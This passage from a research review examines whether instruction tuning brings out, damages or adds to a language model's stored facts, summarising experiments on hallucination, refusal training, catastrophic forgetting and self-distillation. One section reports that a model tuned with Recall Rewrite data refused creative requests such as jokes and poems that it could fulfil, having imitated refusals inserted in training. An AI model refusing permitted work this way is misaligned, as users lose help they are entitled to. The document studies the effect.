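Gekhman and colleagues also found harm to kinds of fact that were absent from the training set. On a separate test of seven relations they had set aside, training on Unknown questions such as where a place is located could lower accuracy on who founded a company. The coefficient for Unknown examples was closer to zero on this test, at −3.0 instead of −8.3. They take the harm to these other relations as support for the view that the model learns to answer without a basis. The result is suggestive, but new facts might do similar damage by interfering with those already stored in the weights.

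In the last experiment, Gekhman and colleagues tested which facts make the best training examples. They tuned each copy of the model on a single category of facts, except for one copy that they tuned on the natural mix.

| Tuned on | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
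| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on MaybeKnown examples helped most. Its advantage over training on HighlyKnown examples came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy with early stopping was 69.9% versus 60.1%. Training on facts that the model produces unreliably seems to make it more reliable on other such facts, which is close to what elicitation means. The natural mix did equally well with early stopping, so a training set apparently needs some MaybeKnown examples, but not only those.

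The most alarming result is in the bottom right of the table. After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts alone, the model missed 44% of the questions it had always answered correctly as a base model. This is an extreme case, since few developers would train for so long on such data. The result also comes from a single model and from questions with answers a few words long.

### What a model says when it is unsure

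*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) predicted, from the way training works, that a model tuned on unfamiliar facts would learn to guess, and that its guesses would resemble the answers that came with those facts. SFT penalises a model for giving the target response a low probability. On a familiar question, the model can reduce the penalty by connecting the question with its answer. On an unfamiliar question, it has little knowledge to connect the two, but it can still reduce the penalty by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess", and expected the model to guess this way whenever a user's question was unfamiliar.

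They tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 7B, and measured a question's familiarity by how well the base model answered it when shown worked examples. The first test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

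On TriviaQA, a model tuned on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. A third training set had as many "I don't know" responses but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions, and the resulting model declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. So the examples of declining have to be attached to the questions that this particular model can't answer, which is the information that Schulman said data writers lack.

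Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern, which complicates Goldberg's claim that RL solves the problem. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Declining to answer scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than declining in the first version and worse in the second. As expected, the first version produced a model that guessed when unsure, and the second produced one that declined.

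For longer texts, declining outright is too crude, since a model may know some of what it needs. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores responses for RL, on text written by the same base model they were tuning. The two models were therefore unfamiliar with the same material, and the reward model learned to give that material low scores. The share of true claims in film and book plots rose from 45% after SFT to 80% after RL, and in biographies from 47% to 64%. With a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses, the shares were only 54% and 53%. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog owned by a boy named Jimmy, while the RL model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets. The RL model still wrote at least as many true claims as the SFT model.

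### Checking real training data claim by claim

People who write instruction data don't usually sort it by what a base model knows, and a single response may contain twenty facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied such data in *Stick to What You Know*. They tuned two recent base models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B and the open OLMo 3 7B, on 3,468 English prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations.

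Their main method, Recall Rewrite, works in five steps.

1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each response into single claims and marks those that depend on knowledge. Opinions, context from the prompt and general reasoning don't count.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each of these claims.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.
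5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it substitutes a refusal.

For Qwen, 8,199 of 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims (20.6%) were unknown. For OLMo, the share was 19.3%. Ordinary instruction data therefore contains many facts that the base model can't reliably produce, as Schulman supposed. The rewriting kept most of the text. The average number of claims per response fell from 18.5 to 16.5, 1,127 responses lost no claims, and 302 became refusals.

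The selection did not depend on whether a claim was true. One response included the correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen's ten answers all gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's matter and energy combined, so the rewriter deleted the claim. Another response attributed some lyrics to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but Qwen's answers always named U2's "Beautiful Day", so the whole response was replaced with a refusal.

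The probing also makes mistakes. Qwen correctly gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in nine of ten answers, but the claim failed because three of the answers named the wrong city. About 19% of the deleted claims had no contradicting answer. Seven refusals replaced responses that had nothing to remove, including a small logic puzzle about pizza.

### FLAME, UNIT and the results for Qwen

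Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with two earlier ways of fitting the data to the model. One came from *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which reported that the usual stages of tuning often increase false claims and that training on unfamiliar text encourages them. Gekhman and colleagues describe one of its experiments, in which a model tuned on responses written with the help of retrieved documents was less factual than one tuned on a pretrained model's unaided responses, presumably because the documents introduced new facts. FLAME therefore replaces the human response with one from the base model whenever a prompt calls for factual knowledge. The full method also includes preference training, which Becker and colleagues left out.

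*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu et al., 2025) introduces UNIT, which estimates how uncertain the model is about each claim and trains the model to answer first, then say which parts it is unsure of. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, UNIT did not significantly change the helpfulness or truthfulness of the responses, which is unsurprising because the doubtful claims stay in. Becker and colleagues used a variant, UNITcut, which deletes the doubtful claims from the training responses. It relies on the probability that the model assigns to a claim in context, which takes less computation than asking questions but is sensitive to wording.

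They also tried their own method, Evidence Rewrite. Like FLAME, it starts from the base model's responses. It then removes whatever Wikipedia doesn't support. The results below are for 500 WildHalu subjects and 500 biographies. The percentages exclude refusals and claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute.

| Tuning of Qwen 3 4B | True claims, WildHalu | True claims, Biography | Refusals, Biography | Number of true claims, Biography |
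|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 76.6% | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 |
| UNITcut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 3 | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 6 | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 |

FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary SFT. The base model's own responses contain falsehoods, and FLAME trains on them unchecked. This is hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' finding that models did better after tuning on their own wrong answers, though choosing among four options may be too different from writing a biography for the comparison to be informative.

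UNITcut reduced false claims less than Recall Rewrite did, but its result is easier to interpret because the model refused no more often than after ordinary SFT and wrote about the same number of true claims in the biographies. Its false claims fell from about 9,000 to about 6,100. Recall Rewrite cut them to about 2,000, but it also halved the number of true claims, and the model declined to write half of the biographies.

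### How refusals affect the scores

Becker and colleagues also report a version of FActScore that averages the share of true claims over all 500 prompts and counts a refusal as fully true. Recall Rewrite raised this score on Biography from 34.1% to 76.4%. A model that refused every prompt would score 100%, and 252 refusals out of 500 alone add 50.4 points. Becker and colleagues say that the higher score reflects a more cautious policy, not better writing at equal coverage.

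The percentage of true claims among the answers rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but this also overstates the improvement, because the people the model declined to write about were mostly the hard ones. For the 248 people both models wrote about, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones (49% true), while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 and 8.0 (56% true). The improvement on the same people is therefore about 8 points, well below the 42-point improvement on the most favorable score.

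Most of Recall Rewrite's refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the claims in the ordinary model's biography were true. The ordinary model described the Danish archer Maja Jager, for example, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. On WildHalu the refusals were less accurate. Eight of the 55 were for subjects on which at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true, including the drug Lovenox, for which all 21 claims were true.

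The refusals also spread to tasks that need no facts. On a test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing such as jokes and poems. The rewriter had put refusals into the training data for prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!", and the model evidently imitated them. This illustrates the other half of Schulman's argument, that a model learns to refuse things it can do when its training data contains such refusals. Average scores on coding, mathematics and other general tests were otherwise close to those after ordinary SFT.

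When the Recall Rewrite model does guess, its guesses are no more accurate than before. In its description of the Pokémon Glaceon, the answer included wings and the wrong type, and 15 of its 22 claims were false. The ordinary model's answer to the same prompt contained four false claims.

### Varying the share of known claims

The methods in the comparison differ in several ways at once, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on Qwen. They used the same prompts each time, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and changed only which knowledge-dependent claims stayed in the answers.

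| Known claims in training answers | True claims, WildHalu | True claims, Biography | Refusals, Biography | Number of true claims, Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |

Training on known claims alone gave the most truthful model, as the guessing view predicts. But the model trained only on unknown claims was about as truthful as the one trained on equal numbers of both. If each unknown claim taught the model to guess a little more, it should have been clearly less truthful. These results therefore don't show the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues reported. Perhaps a moderate amount of unknown material does all the damage, but nobody has tested proportions between 50% and 100% unknown in this way.

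All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. Kang and colleagues' account may explain why. When every answer in the training data contains only known claims, missing knowledge is paired only with refusals, and the model can learn the connection. When half of the claims in the answers are unknown, missing knowledge is paired mostly with confident answers. The training refusals are also needed. In a separate run, Becker and colleagues kept the usual filter but allowed only 100 refusals in the training data, and the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252. Its share of true claims was 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's.

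So much of Recall Rewrite's improvement on Biography comes from teaching the model to decline. This limits what the experiment shows about the content of the answers, because the 51.8% comes from a smaller and probably easier set of people than the 39.5%. The training answers also varied in length, averaging 16.5 claims when all the claims were known and 12.6 when all were unknown. Unknown claims are likely to be more obscure and specific than known ones, so the model may have been imitating a more detailed style of writing.

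### More data and later stages of training

Tuning on far more than 3,468 examples did little to improve truthfulness. Becker and colleagues also tuned Qwen on Tülu 3, a much larger open collection of instruction data. The resulting model made 79.1% true claims on WildHalu and 34.4% on Biography, compared with 76.6% and 36.0% after ordinary SFT on Open Assistant. The larger collection improved general abilities more than truthfulness, as one would expect if nobody had matched its facts to what the model knew. The two collections differ in many ways besides size, so the comparison is rough.

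Later stages of training had a larger effect. The OLMo developers have published a version of the model from the end of each stage, and Becker and colleagues tested these alongside their own versions.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | True claims, WildHalu | True claims, Biography | Refusals, Biography | Number of true claims, Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 77.9% | 30.7% | 9 | 4,638 |
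| Official, after preference training | 76.6% | 45.7% | 200 | 5,230 |
| Official, after RL | 78.5% | 51.8% | 229 | 4,860 |
| Open Assistant, ordinary SFT | 77.9% | 37.3% | 3 | 5,347 |
| Open Assistant, Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 47.3% | 120 | 3,730 |

Recall Rewrite beat every official version on WildHalu, but the final official version did better on Biography and kept more of its true claims. (Its 51.8% matches the figure for Qwen with known claims by coincidence.) Between SFT and the end of RL, the official model's false claims in biographies fell from roughly 10,500 to 4,500, while its true claims rose slightly. This fits Schulman's advice to use a later stage to teach a model when to decline. It also means that later training can partly undo whatever guessing SFT teaches. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether their rewritten data would still help a model that goes through all these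 stages.

### The reply from the elicitation view

Supporters of elicitation can accept nearly all of this. They can say that the experiments count against training a model on facts it doesn't have, which nobody trying to bring out stored facts would choose to do. Gekhman and colleagues read their results as support for the elicitation view. When they removed the Unknown examples, accuracy barely fell even after 50 epochs, and early stopping avoided most of the harm without any filtering. Supporters add that Meta took this lesson into account when tuning its Llama 3 models, trying to match the training examples to what the models had learned in pretraining.

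The reply is a better defence of a method than of instruction tuning as people usually practise it. Around a fifth of the relevant claims in Becker and colleagues' data were unknown to each base model, and a data writer can't spot them by reading. Finding them requires questioning each base model separately. This cost only about $44 for the Open Assistant responses, but developers train on far larger collections. Early stopping costs less, though Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, each with its own best stopping point.

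UNITcut and Recall Rewrite both reduced false claims, but neither got the model to state more of what it had stored. Compared with ordinary SFT, UNITcut left the number of true claims in Qwen's biographies unchanged, and Recall Rewrite halved it. The best evidence of a gain in recall is that tuning on MaybeKnown examples improved results on MaybeKnown questions, which cover facts the base model already produced some of the time. None of the models that Gekhman and colleagues tuned on single categories or on the natural mix got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

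## The view that instruction tuning damages stored facts

On the guessing view, tuning changes what a model does when it lacks an answer. Other researchers think tuning also harms answers the model already has. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the facts from pretraining, so an adjustment that teaches a model the right country for one town may make it give the wrong country for another. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses old knowledge while learning something new.

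If instruction tuning teaches a model to guess, the model should make more false claims about things it never knew, whereas if tuning damages stored facts, the model should fail on questions it used to get right. Gekhman and colleagues saw the second kind of failure in 2024 after training a model for a long time on facts it didn't know, but they didn't establish the cause.

### An earlier case against full fine-tuning

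Ghosh and colleagues argued that full tuning degrades a model's knowledge while LoRA mostly leaves it intact. They traced most false phrases from fully tuned models to training examples on similar subjects. In a follow-up, annotators reworded questions to avoid the concept that seemed to have triggered the borrowed phrase. The models answered some of the reworded questions correctly, so in those cases the fact had evidently survived the tuning.

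The scores reported by Ghosh and colleagues are weaker evidence. Mistral-7B, fully tuned on 52,000 examples, scored 1.20 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 4.29 when tuned with LoRA. But its clarity score was also much lower, at 1.77 compared with 4.88, and a model that had only lost some facts should still write clearly. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, for both methods. A rate that suits LoRA may well be too high for full tuning.

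Adding data also had inconsistent effects. Llama-2-13B's factuality score after full tuning fell from 2.51 to 2.31 as one dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 52,000. With another dataset, the score rose from 2.57 at 1,000 examples to 3.33 at 326,000, which would be unexpected if new facts pushed out old ones.

Some of the false claims also had a simpler cause. LIMA's training responses are long, and models tuned on them padded their answers with made-up claims when they ran out of facts. A model can do this without having lost any stored facts. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the responses, and a model tuned on the short versions hallucinated less.

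### Three groups of facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the damage view with tighter controls. They took questions from EntityQuestions on four relations: the country a place is in, a country's capital, the language of a work, and the country a work comes from. Using the sorting method from the 2024 study, they kept only facts that the base model either always or never produced, and divided them into three groups.

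| Group | Before tuning | Used in training | What its accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | always right | yes, 8,000 questions | learning to answer in the right form |
| Unknown | never right | yes, 8,000 questions | learning new facts |
| Held-out | always right | no | keeping old facts |

Most of the experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. In the first one or two epochs of training, the model learned the form of the task. It got nearly all of the known questions right, and its accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. The fall stopped once the model had learned nearly all the new facts.

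When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of the training set, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. So the new facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the loss. The pattern held in two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy ended at about 85% with the unknown facts and at 95% to 97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on less secure facts, from about 64% to 43% on held-out questions that the small model had answered correctly only some of the time. Training on known facts alone avoided most of this loss, but accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model produces only occasionally when its answers are sampled, dropped from roughly 16% to 4% or 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts makes the model worse at retrieving difficult ones. The drop is awkward for the elicitation view, because these are the facts that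 tuning is supposed to bring out.

### Teaching the task while protecting the facts

If learning new facts causes the damage, a model that learns only the task should avoid it. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by freezing some of the weights so that training could not change them. Language models like Qwen alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research had linked the feed-forward layers to the storage of facts.

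| Weights that training could change | Unknown facts learned | Known facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, trained on known facts only | not applicable | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer questions and kept its old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. The choice of layer seems to matter only because it limits how much the model learns. When only part of each feed-forward layer was trained, the model learned 24% of the unknown facts and its held-out accuracy was 88.3%, between the extremes. In the larger models, training all of the attention weights still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of attention matrix. Developers therefore can't assume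 that a method that prevents forgetting in a small model will also work in a large one.

Freezing does not help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself.

1. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the form of the answers.
2. They saved a frozen copy, the teacher.
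3. They continued training on known and unknown facts together, and penalised the model whenever its probabilities for the next token moved away from the teacher's.

The quantity that training minimises is

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* × *L*(distillation),

where the first term is the usual penalty for giving the target answer a low probability, the second measures the distance from the teacher, and *λ* sets the balance between them (1 in the main experiments). The model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts and still answered 90.8% of the held-out questions, about 2 points below the peak. It was enough to hold the 76 tokens that the teacher considered most likely at each position. Holding 76 random tokens instead gave no protection, which suggests that the damage consists of probability shifting among plausible answers.

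Methods that limit how far the weights move helped much less. The best of them, LoRA, reached 83.4% on held-out questions. This qualifies Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that LoRA leaves pretrained knowledge intact. They trained for three epochs, and LoRA learns more slowly than full tuning, so their LoRA models may have kept old facts because they had learned few new ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned about 95% of the new facts, and by then LoRA had lost most of its advantage.

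### Ordinary instruction data

Unknown trivia makes up less than half of real instruction data, so Kaplan and colleagues tuned the small Qwen model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with responses written by an OpenAI model. They used a language model to pick out the Alpaca examples that contained facts and turn them into short questions. They set some of these questions aside and kept the 229 that the base model always answered correctly when shown worked examples.

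| Accuracy on the 229 questions after epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 81.7% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

Accuracy averaged 82.0% over the three runs before tuning. Under standard tuning it rose to 86.9%, the highest in any run, then fell to 79.5% by the end.

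This curve supports both elicitation and damage. Up to the third epoch, tuning gets the model to state more facts that it had certainly stored, since it could already produce all of them when given worked examples. After that, the model loses those answers and some others. A researcher who stopped at epoch 3 would report a gain of about 5 points. One who compared only the base and final models would report a loss of 2.6 points and might conclude that tuning hardly affects recall.

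Early stopping would not necessarily have helped. A separate test measured how often a judge preferred the model's responses to reference responses. Using that measure to decide when to stop would have meant stopping at epoch 4, by which time factual accuracy had already fallen to 80.3%. At that epoch, the judge preferred 52.3% of the model's responses with self-distillation, 50.5% with standard tuning and 47.2% when only the attention layers were tuned. The first two figures are too close to rank, because the same base model's score varied by up to 2 points between runs.

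The factual results are also noisy. Each question is worth 0.4 points, so the rise to the peak is 11 questions and the fall is 17. The peak is the highest of many measurements, so luck probably inflated it. Kaplan and colleagues also don't say whether they removed the examples behind the test questions from the training data. If they didn't, some of the rise may come from training on the tested facts. The controlled experiment is much better evidence of damage, and the Alpaca test mainly shows that the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

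Released models point the same way. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared Qwen and Llama models before and after instruction tuning, one question at a time. An average can hide losses, because a model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same score. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong, and subtracted the number that would do so if the model had merely guessed luckily the first time. If *p* and *q* are the accuracies before and after tuning and each question has *k* options, that correction is

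(1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *q*).

Forgetting was low to moderate overall, highest for questions about culture and general knowledge, and lower in larger models. The tests were multiple-choice and let the models reason before answering, so they don't measure recall alone.

### Guessing, lack of room or interference

Tuning a model on new facts might damage the facts it already stores in several ways. It may teach the model to answer without a basis, as Schulman argued. The model may run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts about similar things. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places and the countries they were supposedly in.

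They made half of the invented names by combining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other half were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and countries were otherwise alike, and the model learned every new fact of both kinds. If tuning teaches a general habit of guessing, both kinds should do equal harm, and if the model is running out of capacity, harm should grow with the number of facts regardless of the names.

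Training on a million facts about places whose names resembled real ones reduced held-out accuracy by 39 points. When the places had random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real countries in the facts with invented or random ones made little difference, so the place names caused the drop.

Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

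| Invented place | Similarity to real cities | Loss after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against lack of capacity as the explanation, since the model absorbed a million random identifiers with so little harm. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that tuning teaches the model to guess. A model could learn to make up a country for anything that looks like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without ever doing so for Milan. If a habit of guessing spreads to questions in proportion to how closely they resemble the training questions, it would produce the same gradient as interference.

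The model's internal representations offer some further support for interference. In the first epoch, the representations of held-out places shifted by about 5% whichever names the researchers used, presumably because the model was learning the task. The shift then grew to about 11% with name-like places but stayed near 5% with random identifiers. It also stayed near 5% with name-like places when the researchers used self-distillation.

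### How a fact about Bergadena could change one about Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's factual memory as an associative memory, which stores each fact as a link between two vectors (lists of numbers). One vector, the key *k*, represents the subject, such as Milan. The other, *u*, represents the answer, such as Italy. The memory is a single matrix *W*, the sum of the products *u* *k*ᵀ over all stored facts. When someone asks about Milan, each country *y* gets the score

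*s*(*y*, Milan) = *u*(*y*)ᵀ *W* *k*(Milan),

and the model answers with the country that scores highest.

Suppose a training step now teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. The step adds a new product to *W*, and this changes the score of Greece for Milan by

*η* × [*u*(Greece) · (*u*(Greece) − *ū*)] × [*k*(Bergadena) · *k*(Milan)].

Here *η* is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The first bracket sets the strength of the push towards Greece. It shrinks as the model learns the fact, which may be why forgetting levels off. The second bracket is the key overlap, which is large if the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly. Training on a fact about Loc_fcfb46ee produces an equally strong push towards Greece, but it affects Milan less because the overlap is smaller.

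One such push is unlikely to change an answer, but thousands may. For *M* new facts, let *S* be *M* times the average squared overlap with Milan's key. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the probability of forgetting Milan's country depends on

*m* / (*η* √(*S*/*d*)),

where *m* is Italy's original lead over the next country and *d* is the number of dimensions in the vectors. The smaller this quantity is, the more likely the model is to forget. A small lead would also explain why facts that the base model produced unreliably suffered most.

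The account fits the order of the four kinds of name, but it has trouble with comparisons across scales. With the measured similarity of 0.45 as the overlap, a million random identifiers give an *S* of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, because a squared overlap is at most 1. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Much of the 0.45 may be harmless similarity that all text shares inside the model, but the derivation doesn't separate this out.

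The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during tuning, although the researchers' measurements show them moving. It further assumes that no two new facts share an answer, but in their experiments, some do. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative. The experiments support interference between similar names whether or not this model of it is right.

### Whether the damaged facts are gone

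Kaplan and colleagues accept that the interference may damage recall and leave the facts themselves intact.

Instruction tuning can lower a model's score without damaging its stored facts or its ability to recall them. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions with answers that included explanations. The model's exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. They examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before tuning, and found that 77.3% of the new answers were too wordy or in the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers.

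Wordiness probably did not cause the fall in Kaplan and colleagues' controlled experiment, where training and test questions had the same form and the training set without unknown facts caused no such fall. Wordiness could have affected the Alpaca test, because Alpaca's responses are often longer than a trivia answer.

Chen and colleagues also tried a form of self-distillation that kept the model close to the base model's predictions on Wikipedia text. This recovered about a third of Llama's lost accuracy on TriviaQA but almost none of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's. Most of the lost answers they examined had problems of expression, so the method may have restored brief answering more than it protected facts.

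Accuracy can also fall too suddenly for erasure to be a plausible cause. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which accuracy on a first task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps on a second. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half, where a model that had lost the knowledge should score close to zero. They concluded that the knowledge had survived.

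Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can lose facts both temporarily and permanently in the same training run. As a model learned new facts, its recall of old ones collapsed, recovered without further training on them, and then slowly eroded. They trace the collapse to a shift of all the old representations in a common direction, which hides the facts but preserves the representations' positions relative to one another. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. The later erosion came from changes to individual facts and was permanent.

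By that standard, some of the damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments may be lasting. When they trained on name-like places, the representations of held-out places shifted together and also moved relative to one another. But they didn't try to recover the missing answers with other prompts or brief retraining, so the fall from 93% to 78% is an upper limit on the permanent loss. If most of those facts survive, tuning made them harder to elicit, and better training or prompting might bring them back.

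### Questions the model could never answer

Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before tuning. This is a sensible way to measure damage, but it excludes the questions where guessing should do the most harm.

Self-distillation might do nothing to prevent guessing. The teacher had trained only on questions with answers, so it had no examples of refusals to pass on. Kaplan and colleagues report no results for unknown questions left out of the training set, and they don't separate false answers from refusals. Their experiments are good evidence that new facts can make a model lose answers it had, and that similar names make this worse. But we can't tell from them how many of a tuned model's hallucinations come from such losses rather than from never having stored the facts.

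## Whether the missing answers are stored in the model

Elicitation can fix failures of recall, but it can't supply facts that the model didn't store during pretraining. So the elicitation view holds only if many of the answers a model fails to give are already in its weights.

Researchers cannot read facts directly off a model's weights, so they look for indirect evidence. They test whether the model can complete a sentence from its training data that probably stated the fact, whether the right answer appears among many samples, or whether a signal inside the network distinguishes the right answer from wrong ones. None of this evidence is conclusive. Clues in the surrounding text can help a model complete a sentence even if it hasn't stored the fact, a right answer among a thousand may be luck, and an internal signal may mean only that the model can recognise an answer it would never produce.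 A model can also fail any of these tests on a fact it does store.

### Facts that models can complete but not recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts missing from a model from facts that are stored but inaccessible. They built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, and sampled eight answers to every question from each of 13 models. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

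| Questions | What the model receives | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 completion | the Wikipedia text, cut off just before Paterson's name | encoding |
| 1 question in context | the same text, then a question asking for the bassist | encoding |
| 2 direct questions | a question asking for the bassist, in two wordings | knowing |
| 2 reversed questions | a question that names Paterson and asks for the band, in two wordings | knowing |
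| 4 multiple-choice questions | the direct and reversed questions with four options | recognition |

A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four direct and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding without reasoning, meaning the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. They tested knowing both with and without it. This gives five profiles:

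- encoding failure, where the model neither encodes nor knows the fact
- recall failure, where it encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with reasoning
- direct recall, where it encodes the fact and knows it without reasoning
- recall with reasoning, where it encodes the fact but knows it only with reasoning
- inference without encoding, where it fails both encoding tasks but knows the fact with reasoning.

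The table gives the share of facts with each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
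| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts despite encoding them. If these figures are right, the weights of such models hold the correct answers to most of the questions they get wrong about Wikipedia subjects, and some method might still elicit many of those answers.

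The failures were more common for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts about popular subjects and only 63.3% of those about obscure ones. Reversed questions were also harder for nearly every model. That difficulty disappeared with multiple-choice options, where nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones. A model that can pick Love and Money from a list when given Paterson's name has evidently stored some link in that direction, even if it can't produce the band's name unaided.

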